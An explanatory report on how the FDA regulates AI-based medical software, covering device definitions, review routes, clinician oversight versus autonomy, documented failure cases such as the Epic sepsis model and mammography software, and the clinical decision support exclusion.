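# Safety and Autonomy in Medical AI Software: Clinician Oversight and FDA Pre-Market Review

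## What medical AI software is and how the FDA regulates it

AI/ML medical software uses artificial intelligence, most often machine learning, for a medical purpose. In machine learning, a program derives rules for reading a scan or estimating a risk from many past examples, such as images labeled by doctors, rather than having developers write the rules. Hospitals use this software to find tumors on scans and abnormal rhythms in heart recordings, and patients use it at home in wearable heart monitors. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices.

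Medical AI software varies widely in how much it leaves to clinicians. ImageChecker, which reached the market in 1998, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist reviews the marks and decides whether the patient needs more tests. LumineticsCore analyzes photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, and its result determines whether the patient should see an eye specialist, without a clinician reading the photographs first. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a consulting firm's guide, describes ImageChecker as the first radiology product on the FDA's list of AI devices and LumineticsCore as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. Autonomy here means how far software determines or carries out a medical action without a clinician's decision. A radiologist can ignore an ImageChecker mark on a harmless spot, but if LumineticsCore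 misses disease, nobody else is checking the photographs during that visit.

Two numbers describe how often a product of either kind is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom the software correctly flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose that 1,000 women have a mammogram, that 10 of them have cancer, and that the software has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. (These figures are invented to show the arithmetic.)

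| | Women with cancer | Women without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Software flags the image | 9 | 99 |
| Software does not flag it | 1 | 891 |

The software finds nine of the ten cancers. It also flags 99 healthy women, so only 9 of the 108 flagged women, about 8%, have cancer. Most flags are false, even though both percentages look high, because the disease is rare among the women screened. A developer can usually raise one percentage, while lowering the other, by moving the threshold, the score above which the software flags an image. A lower threshold means fewer missed cancers and more false alarms. Where to set it depends on what happens after the flag, especially whether a clinician will also look at the image.

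### When software is a device

The FDA has authority over medical software only if the software is legally a "device". The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* reproduces the definition from section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The definition covers instruments, machines and similar articles meant to diagnose a disease or another condition, or to prevent, treat, ease or cure a disease. The FDA calls software that meets this definition without any hardware of its own "software as a medical device". Software can also be part of a physical device, like the program inside an ultrasound scanner.

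Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for legislators, lists what the act excluded: software for running a health facility, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and software that only transfers, stores or displays certain data. The act also excluded some decision support software for clinicians if it meets certain conditions.

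For everything else, the question is intended use, meaning the product's general purpose. The FDA's *Step 1*, the opening page of an online guide for software developers, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. The agency can infer that intent from what the company says, including in sales conversations, from the product's design, or from the circumstances in which the company distributes it, so the maker's private thoughts do not settle the matter. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. A maker may add a narrower purpose, such as making incisions in the cornea, on the label or orally during a sale. The FDA calls this narrower statement the indications for use, which describe the condition the device addresses and the patients it is for.

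The FDA applies this test to each function of a program separately, so one product can be partly a device. *FDA Oversight*, a Bipartisan Policy Center brief (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), gives the example of software that transcribes a doctor's notes. The transcription would probably fall outside FDA oversight, but if the same software also suggests diagnoses or treatments, the FDA could regulate those functions as a device.

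This gives makers considerable influence over their own regulation. Sandalow and colleagues report that some developers design tools to stay outside the FDA's jurisdiction, for instance by avoiding explicit medical claims or presenting the product as a wellness aid. Consumers may not realize that the FDA never reviewed these tools. The agency also chooses not to enforce its requirements for some products that legally are devices, such as apps for logging weight or for medication reminders, because their risk is low. Under this policy, called enforcement discretion, the FDA does not expect makers to register or submit anything for review.

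### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 types of medical device into three classes by risk. Class I holds the lowest-risk types, such as tongue depressors, and the FDA exempts about three quarters of them from review before sale. Class II is for moderate risk, and the Congressional Research Service reports that it includes most AI-enabled devices so far. Class III is for implants, devices that sustain life, and devices that could present an unreasonable risk of illness or injury.

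All devices are subject to general controls, which include registration with the FDA, good manufacturing practice, and the reporting of injuries and malfunctions. For class II devices, the FDA can add special controls, which are requirements for one type of device. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives performance standards, special labeling and data requirements as examples. Class III devices need pre-market approval in addition to the general controls.

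Sandalow and colleagues list three considerations in assessing a product's risk: the severity of the patient's condition, the harm an error could do, and the extent of human oversight. The FDA therefore already takes into account whether a clinician checks the output when it decides how strictly to treat a product.

Pre-market review, the FDA's examination of a device before it may be sold, takes one of three main routes.

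**510(k) clearance** is the usual route for class II devices. The maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. According to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, the comparison covers intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance tests. Some 510(k) submissions require clinical evidence, but many do not. The maker has to show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate, but does not have to prove independently that patients do better with it.

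**De Novo classification** is for new kinds of device that have no predicate. By law, a new type of device that was not on the market before 1976 starts in class III, regardless of its risk. In a De Novo request, a manufacturer asks the FDA to place the device in class I or II instead, because general controls, alone or with special controls, are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and the device can serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions, according to FDA training slides.

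**Pre-market approval** (PMA) is the most demanding route and the normal one for class III devices. The maker must supply valid scientific evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, not just compare it with an older product. The evidence must include clinical data, often from trials, which makes the route expensive.

Intended use matters again at this stage, and a change in autonomy can change it. A company with clearance for software that marks mammograms for a radiologist might want to sell the same algorithm as a product that decides alone which women need follow-up. Even if the code were identical, the intended use would be different, so the company could not use its marking tool as the predicate. It would need an autonomous predicate, a De Novo classification or a PMA.

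### How many AI devices the FDA has authorized

The FDA publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized since 1995. In September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 in the previous count (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). IntuitionLabs dates that version to September 4 and its most recent decision to June 29, so the list does not yet include authorizations from the second half of the year.

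By Mesko's tally, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices (96%) came through 510(k) clearance, 40 through De Novo, and 21 through pre-market approval. Strictly, only those 21 are "FDA-approved", though press reports often use the term for all of them, as does Mesko's own title. Radiology accounts for 1,230 devices, about 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. Mesko attributes radiology's lead to how well deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most image recognition, suits a field that relies on images.

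Authorizations have grown steeply. The list has 42 in total for the two decades through 2015, 235 for 2024 and 335 for 2025. Yearly figures shift slightly between versions because the FDA sometimes adds older devices late. For example, MedTech Dive, a trade publication that tracks the list, counted 331 for 2025 in the March 2026 version.

The total is only a rough guide to AI use because it reflects how much AI/ML medical software the FDA has reviewed and recognized as AI, not how much American clinics run. The FDA warns in its introduction to the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, that it is "not a comprehensive resource". Staff find entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of authorizations, so they can miss a device whose summary does not mention AI. A single product can also appear more than once, since a substantial change to a device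 generally requires a new submission. The list also leaves out all software that falls outside the definition of a device or under enforcement discretion.

Mesko writes that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, which produces new text or images. But in March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI application from the company RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up development and review but does not allow the company to sell it. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on regulating generative AI devices and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

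### After a device goes on sale

Post-market monitoring checks how a device performs once it is on the market. The Congressional Research Service points out that pre-market review evaluates a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. AI software fits that assumption poorly because makers expect to update it. Even software that never changes can be used under conditions its developers did not test, such as different scanners or a different mix of patients.

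Makers must already report adverse events, meaning injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and the FDA can order a recall. For some class II devices, special controls include further surveillance. But an adverse event can be reported only if someone notices the problem and connects it to the device. This is easier when a pump breaks than when software fails to mark a tumor, because the error may not be discovered until years later.

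The FDA is now taking a more active approach by paying ECRI, a nonprofit that works on health care safety, to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in real use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on December 3, 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (康, 2026), volunteer hospitals will supply 12 months of operating data, and ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory. The project has no findings yet, but results will appear on a public website. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said that a device with excellent pre-market results may perform very differently in another hospital with different patients and routines. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he also urged hospitals that buy AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

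### The industry's answer to safety and autonomy concerns

People worry that AI/ML medical software will harm patients by being wrong, or that it will act without a clinician deciding. A common answer is to limit the software to providing information, keep a clinician in control, and leave FDA pre-market review as it is. AdvaMed, the trade association of medical device makers, gives a version of this answer in its fact sheet *Artificial Intelligence in Medtech*. Its members would bear the cost of stricter rules.

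An AdvaMed fact sheet, aimed mainly at proposals for state regulation, says that clinicians and patients largely use today's products "to augment decision making". It says the devices are predominantly "not making independent decisions on diagnoses or treatment pathways" and instead give the clinician data and imaging results. The FDA reviews AI devices by the same process as all other devices. Most are 510(k)-cleared, which AdvaMed takes to mean that they resemble products already on the market and do not pose a high risk. AdvaMed adds that the algorithms in authorized devices are "locked", so they do not keep learning in use, and that the FDA must authorize significant modifications. It considers these checks, together with adverse event reports and recalls, sufficient. It argues that further reporting duties would raise costs and slow down new products without making anyone safer.

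The reasoning is roughly that the FDA has checked that the output is good enough for its stated use, and that the output is only information, which a clinician can disregard if they see that it is wrong.

AdvaMed supports leaving review as it is in the sense that it opposes new burdens, but it would welcome a lighter burden than the current one. In its *AI Policy Roadmap*, addressed to Congress, AdvaMed asks that the FDA remain the lead regulator but be more flexible with predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a maker describes future changes to a device in advance, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry them out without a new submission. AdvaMed objects that FDA guidance rules out these plans for certain types of submission without any basis in the statute.

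AdvaMed uses the word "predominantly" because it is describing most of what companies sell today, but not all of it. The roadmap's examples of FDA-authorized products include an autonomous system that screens adults with diabetes for eye disease and gives its result without a clinician interpreting the image.

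## How medical AI software harms patients, and what autonomy adds

A wrong output from AI/ML medical software injures a patient only when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. For example, a radiologist may overlook a tumor that the software left unmarked, or a patient may inject the wrong dose because an app recommended it. The harm therefore depends on the kind of error and on who decides what to do with the output.

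### Missed disease and false alarms

When software misses a disease, treatment starts late or never. How much of that harm the software causes depends on what would have happened without it. If a radiologist reads every mammogram with the usual care and the software only adds marks, a tumor it fails to mark leaves the patient no worse off than if the software hadn't been used. But if the radiologist has started to assume that unmarked images are normal, the software has made a missed tumor more likely. With an autonomous system such as LumineticsCore, no clinician also reads the images to correct a miss.

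False alarms usually do less harm to each person, but they affect many more people. A healthy woman may have extra scans and a biopsy, and a patient the software wrongly flags for an infection may get unnecessary antibiotics. False alarms also take up staff's attention and make them slower to respond to later alerts, including true ones.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how common the disease is. In the mammogram example above, where 1% of the women had cancer, only about 8% of the flags were true. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV), and the general formula is:

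PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and only the prevalence changes, the same software gives very different results:

| Prevalence among 10,000 people | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
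|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 999 | 0.9% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 900 | 50% |

A hospital could buy a product that worked well in a specialist clinic, use it to screen everyone who comes in, and find that nearly every alarm is false even though the code has no faults.

Real screening looks like the top row. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* (2024) reports that an AI system reading mammograms alone had a sensitivity of 67.1% and a specificity of 93.0%, and that only 1.5% of the women it flagged had cancer. Among the women flagged by radiologists in the same study, 0.5% had cancer, because the radiologists called back about three times as many women while finding about the same number of cancers. A low PPV therefore does not prove that software does worse than people, but it does mean that someone has to sort the true alarms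 from the false ones.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of electronic patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong published an external validation of the model, meaning a test by people other than the developer on patients whose data the developer had not used. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, the model missed two of every three patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven of every eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that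 the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that external validations of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, worse than chance, to 0.83.

A missed alert can harm a patient by delaying treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites earlier research that associates each hour of delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality. But Wong's 2021 study measured how well the model predicted sepsis. Doctors may have recognized the sepsis without an alert, so the study did not show that any patient died because of a missed one.

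Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. They also identify a possible weakness in the first version, which used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that relies on the order may come too late to be useful.

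The new version did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When each version was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The burden on staff is still heavy, because a hospital has to handle or silence roughly 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that will begin within 12 hours.

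The differences between hospitals matter as much as the average. A sensitivity of 60% corresponded to a score of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients whom Michigan's would catch. The model also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Their definition of sepsis counted only patients who eventually received antibiotics and had a culture taken, which leaves out any case that both the software and the doctors missed. They also did not measure whether the new version reduces deaths.

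The 2021 findings are therefore out of date for the current product, but they still apply to hospitals using the first version. Epic reported that 95 health care organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

### Unfamiliar machines, unequal performance and updates

Machine learning software can fail on inputs that differ from the examples it learned from, even when a clinician can't see the difference. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program that used X-ray machines from three manufacturers. With the same score threshold for all machines, the product's sensitivity was 90.5% on the Siemens and GE machines and 65.7% on the Philips machine. It missed 16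 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 12 of those 16 were on Philips images.

The cause was a general shift in scores. Cancers found at screening had a median score of about 75 on the Siemens and GE machines but only 28 on the Philips machine. A radiologist who had learned on a Siemens machine to treat 28 as reassuring would be wrong to do the same with a Philips image. Lowering the threshold for Philips raised sensitivity to 77.1%, still well below the others. An executive at the software's manufacturer told Blum and colleagues that most training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which is consistent with the shift but doesn't prove that the training data caused it. The Philips figures are imprecise because they are based on only 35 cancers. No woman was harmed, because the researchers ran the software on old images. They simulated decisions by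 the AI alone, although the manufacturer intends the software for use alongside a radiologist.

Software can also work less well for one group of patients, and a good average can hide this. Suppose a hypothetical product finds 92% of cancers in a group that makes up nine tenths of the cancer patients, and 72% in the remaining tenth. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, and a hospital that sees only that figure has no reason to worry. But the product misses 28 of every 100 cancers in the smaller group, compared with 8 of every 100 in the larger one.

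Makers seldom publish the numbers that would reveal such a gap. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no reported bias assessment for 631 of 691 devices (91.3%), though this does not show that those devices are biased. Two large evaluations did check for bias and found little evidence of it. Wong and colleagues saw no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity in the second Epic model beyond those that followed from how common sepsis was in each group. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), which evaluated Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service, reported no systematic demographic disparities.

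In the British evaluation, the software performed well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but when the team connected it to 12 working sites, without letting it affect care, the incoming images differed enough that the threshold needed resetting. Hospitals also change their equipment over time. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) covered 498 British mammography systems and found a range of image-processing versions and settings, some of which alter how an image looks. The audit did not test AI software on those images, but it shows how the input to an unchanged program can change.

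An update to medical AI software can make it worse for some patients even when it clearly improves results overall. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an old and a new version of the mammography product Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but 11 of the 737 lost that score. Among 200 interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due, 23 gained the highest score and 24 lost it.

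For 20 of those 24 women, both radiologists had judged the mammogram normal. If the clinic had been using the software, the old version's score might have been the only warning, and the update would have removed it. A clinic that tracked only average performance would see an improvement. With generative AI, the change may not come from the device's maker, because many products run on a model that another company supplies and updates.

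### Fabricated and unsafe text

A program that marks mammograms can put a mark in the wrong place, but it cannot invent a drug allergy, as generative AI can. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, lists risks that the FDA describes in its August 2026 discussion paper, including "confabulations", false content that may look authentic to the user. If software summarizes a patient's record and adds a diagnosis the patient never had, the false sentence looks just like the true ones. A doctor can find the error only by checking the record, which is the work the summary was meant to save. If the doctor doesn't check, the invented diagnosis may affect the next prescription.

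Text can also be dangerous without containing a false statement. A chatbot might reassure someone whose symptoms call for an ambulance, or send every user to an emergency department. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consulting firm Innolitics, reports that the FDA's paper treats both as failures. The tradeoff between missed emergencies and false alarms is old, but with a chatbot it depends on a conversation in which the patient may mention the decisive symptom late or not at all.

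There is little evidence of injuries from regulated generative AI, partly because hardly any such products exist. Mesko counted none, but Innolitics identifies one, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says that UpDoc uses a language model to conduct the conversation and a fixed protocol to determine the medical steps, so the two sources may differ mainly over what counts as a generative AI device. Patients also use general-purpose chatbots to diagnose themselves, and any resulting harm is unlikely to appear in the FDA's device reports.

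### Reports of injury and the question of cause

The most serious allegations about AI-enabled devices concern surgery. The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its seller, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, compared FDA reports from before and after the change. In about three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterward, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were reported injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

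Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery, and both have sued. A lawyer for one of them told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is right, having a surgeon in control did not help, because he needed to know where his instruments were to overrule the display, and he was relying on the display to tell him.

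None of this proves that the AI caused the injuries. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations for either period, so wider use could explain part of the rise, as could more diligent reporting. To establish cause, an investigator would need to know what the screen showed at the moment of injury, where the instrument actually was, and whether the older software would have shown the same thing.

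At least 16 other reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognize abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed one event, that some of the other incidents came from data display problems, and that no patient was harmed. It did not fully explain each incident to Reuters, and outsiders have little means of checking its conclusions.

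Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 across all products on the FDA's AI list. Only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Many AI-enabled devices are physical machines that include some AI, so the other reports may concern either a hardware fault, such as a broken cable, or a bad prediction.

Researchers who have systematically studied the reports doubt that such reports can measure the safety of AI at all. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, and most reports concerned either a blood glucose meter or a laboratory system that identifies microbes. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Two described deaths, but each either said the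 death was unrelated to the device or gave no sign that the device was involved. No report gave the location of the event, and 73% did not say whether the person reporting was a health professional.

In other samples, too, most products had no reported adverse events. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* counted 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, but they involved only 36 of its 691 devices. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found American adverse-event reports for 52 of 903 devices. When they added safety notices from European regulators, the most common problems were software problems (38 devices), use the maker did not expect (31), and unexpected output (26).

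A lack of reports does not show that the other devices are safe. The reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death, but Babic and colleagues argue that the typical failures of AI fit none of the FDA's usual constructs for a malfunction. The Swiss mammography software ran as designed on Philips images but gave scores that were too low. A radiologist who later learned of one missed cancer would probably have attributed it to a difficult image, and researchers saw the pattern only when they compared thousands of images. A large number of reports can also mislead. Babic and colleagues note that the two products with the most reports may simply have unusually conscientious makers.

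### The FDA's two axes of risk

TruDi left every movement to the surgeon, while LumineticsCore makes a diagnosis on its own, and it is not obvious which deserves more caution. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, offers a way to think about this by separating what software does from what happens if it is wrong. The paper concerns generative AI, and the FDA states that it is neither guidance nor a proposed policy change.

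*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) divides the first axis, the software's activity, into four levels. Non-directive information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease, leaves the user to decide what to do. Action-directing information points to a particular action, such as going to an emergency department now. At the third level, the software takes an action under a clinician's supervision, and at the fourth, it acts with full autonomy. The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe, and risk rises along both axes.

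Innolitics reports several of the FDA's examples. Four of them show how the axes work together:

| | Less severe if wrong | More severe if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Software directs an action** | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Tells a patient how to adjust basal insulin |
| **Software acts autonomously** | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

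Basal insulin is the long-acting background dose that many people with diabetes inject. Too much can push blood sugar low enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, possibly while the patient is asleep. Software that only advises on the dose can still cause this harm, because the patient may follow the advice within minutes, without anyone else checking it. For strep throat, a test has already confirmed the infection and the treatment is routine. An error could still be serious if the patient is allergic to the drug, though a pharmacist might catch it. Clot-dissolving drugs can protect a stroke patient's brain, but if bleeding caused the stroke, they can make the bleeding fatal.

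The paper ranks the autonomous antibiotic below the autonomous stroke treatment and places insulin advice high even though the output is only information. The examples show why insulin advice could be riskier overall than autonomous antibiotics, depending on how much weight each axis gets. Lenz compares the axes to the probability and severity of harm, the two quantities in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. Autonomy mainly affects the probability because it removes a person who might have stopped the error.

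Suppose that software gives 10,000 recommendations and 100 are dangerously wrong. If a clinician reviews them and catches 60 of the errors, 40 affect patients. If the software acts alone, all 100 do. If it advises patients directly and they catch 10, 90 do. Software that advises is safer than software that acts only to the extent that the person receiving the advice can recognize a bad recommendation and has time to reject it. Clinicians often fail to reject bad recommendations because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

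Innolitics reports that, under the FDA's paper, software for patients may rank higher on the consequence axis because patients cannot check the output as a clinician could. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" to a specific instruction does not make it less directive. The agency would also look at how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chatbot that begins by explaining what basal insulin is may end by recommending a dose.

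Removing the clinician can sometimes remove a source of harm too. A sepsis alert helps only if a nurse or doctor still responds to it after 20 or more false ones, and software that ordered a blood test by itself would not be subject to this alarm fatigue. The consequence axis helps identify where that might be acceptable. An unnecessary blood test does little harm, far less than an unnecessary clot-dissolving drug.

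Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that the framework does not specify how much evidence the FDA would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The framework also does not determine whether a given function is a device, so software could rank high on both axes and still escape review if it does not legally qualify as one.

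## Limiting software to informing clinicians

A developer can make a wrong output less dangerous by having software inform a clinician instead of acting by itself. Since 2016, this choice has also affected whether the FDA regulates the software, because the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support (CDS) software from the legal definition of a device. CDS software gives information or recommendations for a decision about a patient's care, such as a list of suitable drugs. The exclusion, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, has four criteria. Roughly, the software must work with ordinary medical information, offer recommendations to a health care professional, and let that professional check the reasons for them.

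The FDA calls software that meets all four criteria "non-device CDS". This software gets no pre-market review, and its maker has no duty under device law to report injuries. Its informational role replaces FDA review, and a clinician who notices an error may be the only protection left. AdvaMed's argument relies on both FDA review and the informational role, as if each added to the protection the other gives.

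The government can bring excluded software back under device regulation if officials give notice, take comments and find that the software is "reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences". FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes this procedure and explains how the agency interprets the criteria. This guidance isn't binding, but a maker that ignores it risks a dispute with the agency. The FDA published the first final version in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. On January 29 it issued the current version, which corrects two pages that still contained old wording about time-critical decisions.

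### The four criteria

To meet **Criterion 1**, software must not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor. One program that passes takes a patient's age, sex and radiologist's report of low bone density, and lists options for follow-up, such as exercise or regular scans. A program that highlights abnormalities in the image itself fails because it analyzes the image, even if its suggestions to the doctor are equally modest.

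ImageChecker therefore remains a device subject to FDA review, even though it only marks spots for a radiologist to consider. The same is true of most other radiology software.

Whether measurements count as medical information or a pattern depends on how many there are and how close together they are taken. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA also counts five successive intervals between heartbeats as a pattern, while routine blood pressure readings from separate appointments generally aren't one. It acknowledges a continuum between the two.

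**Criterion 2 requires the software to display, analyze or print medical information.** The FDA takes this to mean the kind of information that clinicians might discuss with each other or with a patient, as long as "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies, support its relevance. A program that uses cholesterol levels and demographics to list suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs meets the criterion. A program that turns a radiologist's findings into a proposed diagnosis does not meet it if the program draws on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

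Results from other devices also count as medical information. One of the FDA's examples is "twelve CAD annotations are present", meaning that computer-aided detection software has marked twelve spots on an image. A second program could use that count to suggest follow-up tests without analyzing the image. If this program met the other criteria, the FDA would have reviewed only the detection software, and any mistake in the marks would carry over into the suggestion.

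**Criterion 3 requires the software to support health care professionals or give them recommendations.** These professionals include nurses, pharmacists and technologists as well as doctors. A program meets the criterion if it gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for a patient already diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. An app that patients with diabetes use to calculate their insulin dose fails because its users are not professionals. The FDA also says that software fails if it gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive", because it directs the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it.

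**Criterion 4 requires that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation**, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Two of the FDA's examples differ almost only on this point. One program ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It gives the oncologist the full study reports, explains how strong each study is, and identifies the ones that best match the patient, so it meets the criterion. The other program ranks depression treatments by the same method but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies. It fails the criterion and is therefore a device, even if its ranking is just as good.

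The FDA recommends that makers disclose the software's purpose, its inputs, the data behind the algorithm, and the results of validation studies. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. These disclosures can help a careful reader, but the FDA does not check them before sale, and the guidance sets no minimum accuracy. The criterion depends on whether the maker intends the software to make review possible, not on whether clinicians actually review anything.

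### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the January 2026 revision would "cut unnecessary regulation" and promote innovation. The main change is that the FDA now declines to regulate some of the software that fails criterion 3. The statute is the same, and the FDA still holds that a single specific output fails that criterion. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (Covington, 2026) and *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), analyses from two law firms, compare the old and new wording in detail.

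| Issue | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails criterion 3, so the software is a device | Still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | The FDA deleted this statement and lists several risk scores it will not regulate |
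| Time-critical decisions | Software fails criterion 3 | Software fails criterion 4 |
| Automation bias | A reason for the limits in criterion 3 | A reason for the limits in criterion 4 |
| Disclosure of the basis | Detailed account of inputs, algorithm, data and validation | Largely the same list, with detail suited to the user and the most relevant information first |

Under the old rule on single recommendations, a developer seemed to need to list alternatives to stay outside device regulation, even if a patient's history left only one suitable antibiotic. The new policy removes that incentive to list unsuitable options, but Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". One of the FDA's examples is software that may present a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But software can misjudge what is improbable, and a program that dismisses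 the correct diagnosis too early will show the doctor only a wrong one when a list would have helped.

For urgent decisions, the change is mostly in the FDA's legal reasoning. The agency still regulates software for these decisions, but it now argues that a clinician in a hurry can't independently review the basis of a recommendation. That argument is easier to connect to the statute, which mentions independent review but not urgency. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and sends an alert, as the Epic model does, as a device function for this reason and because it gives a specific output.

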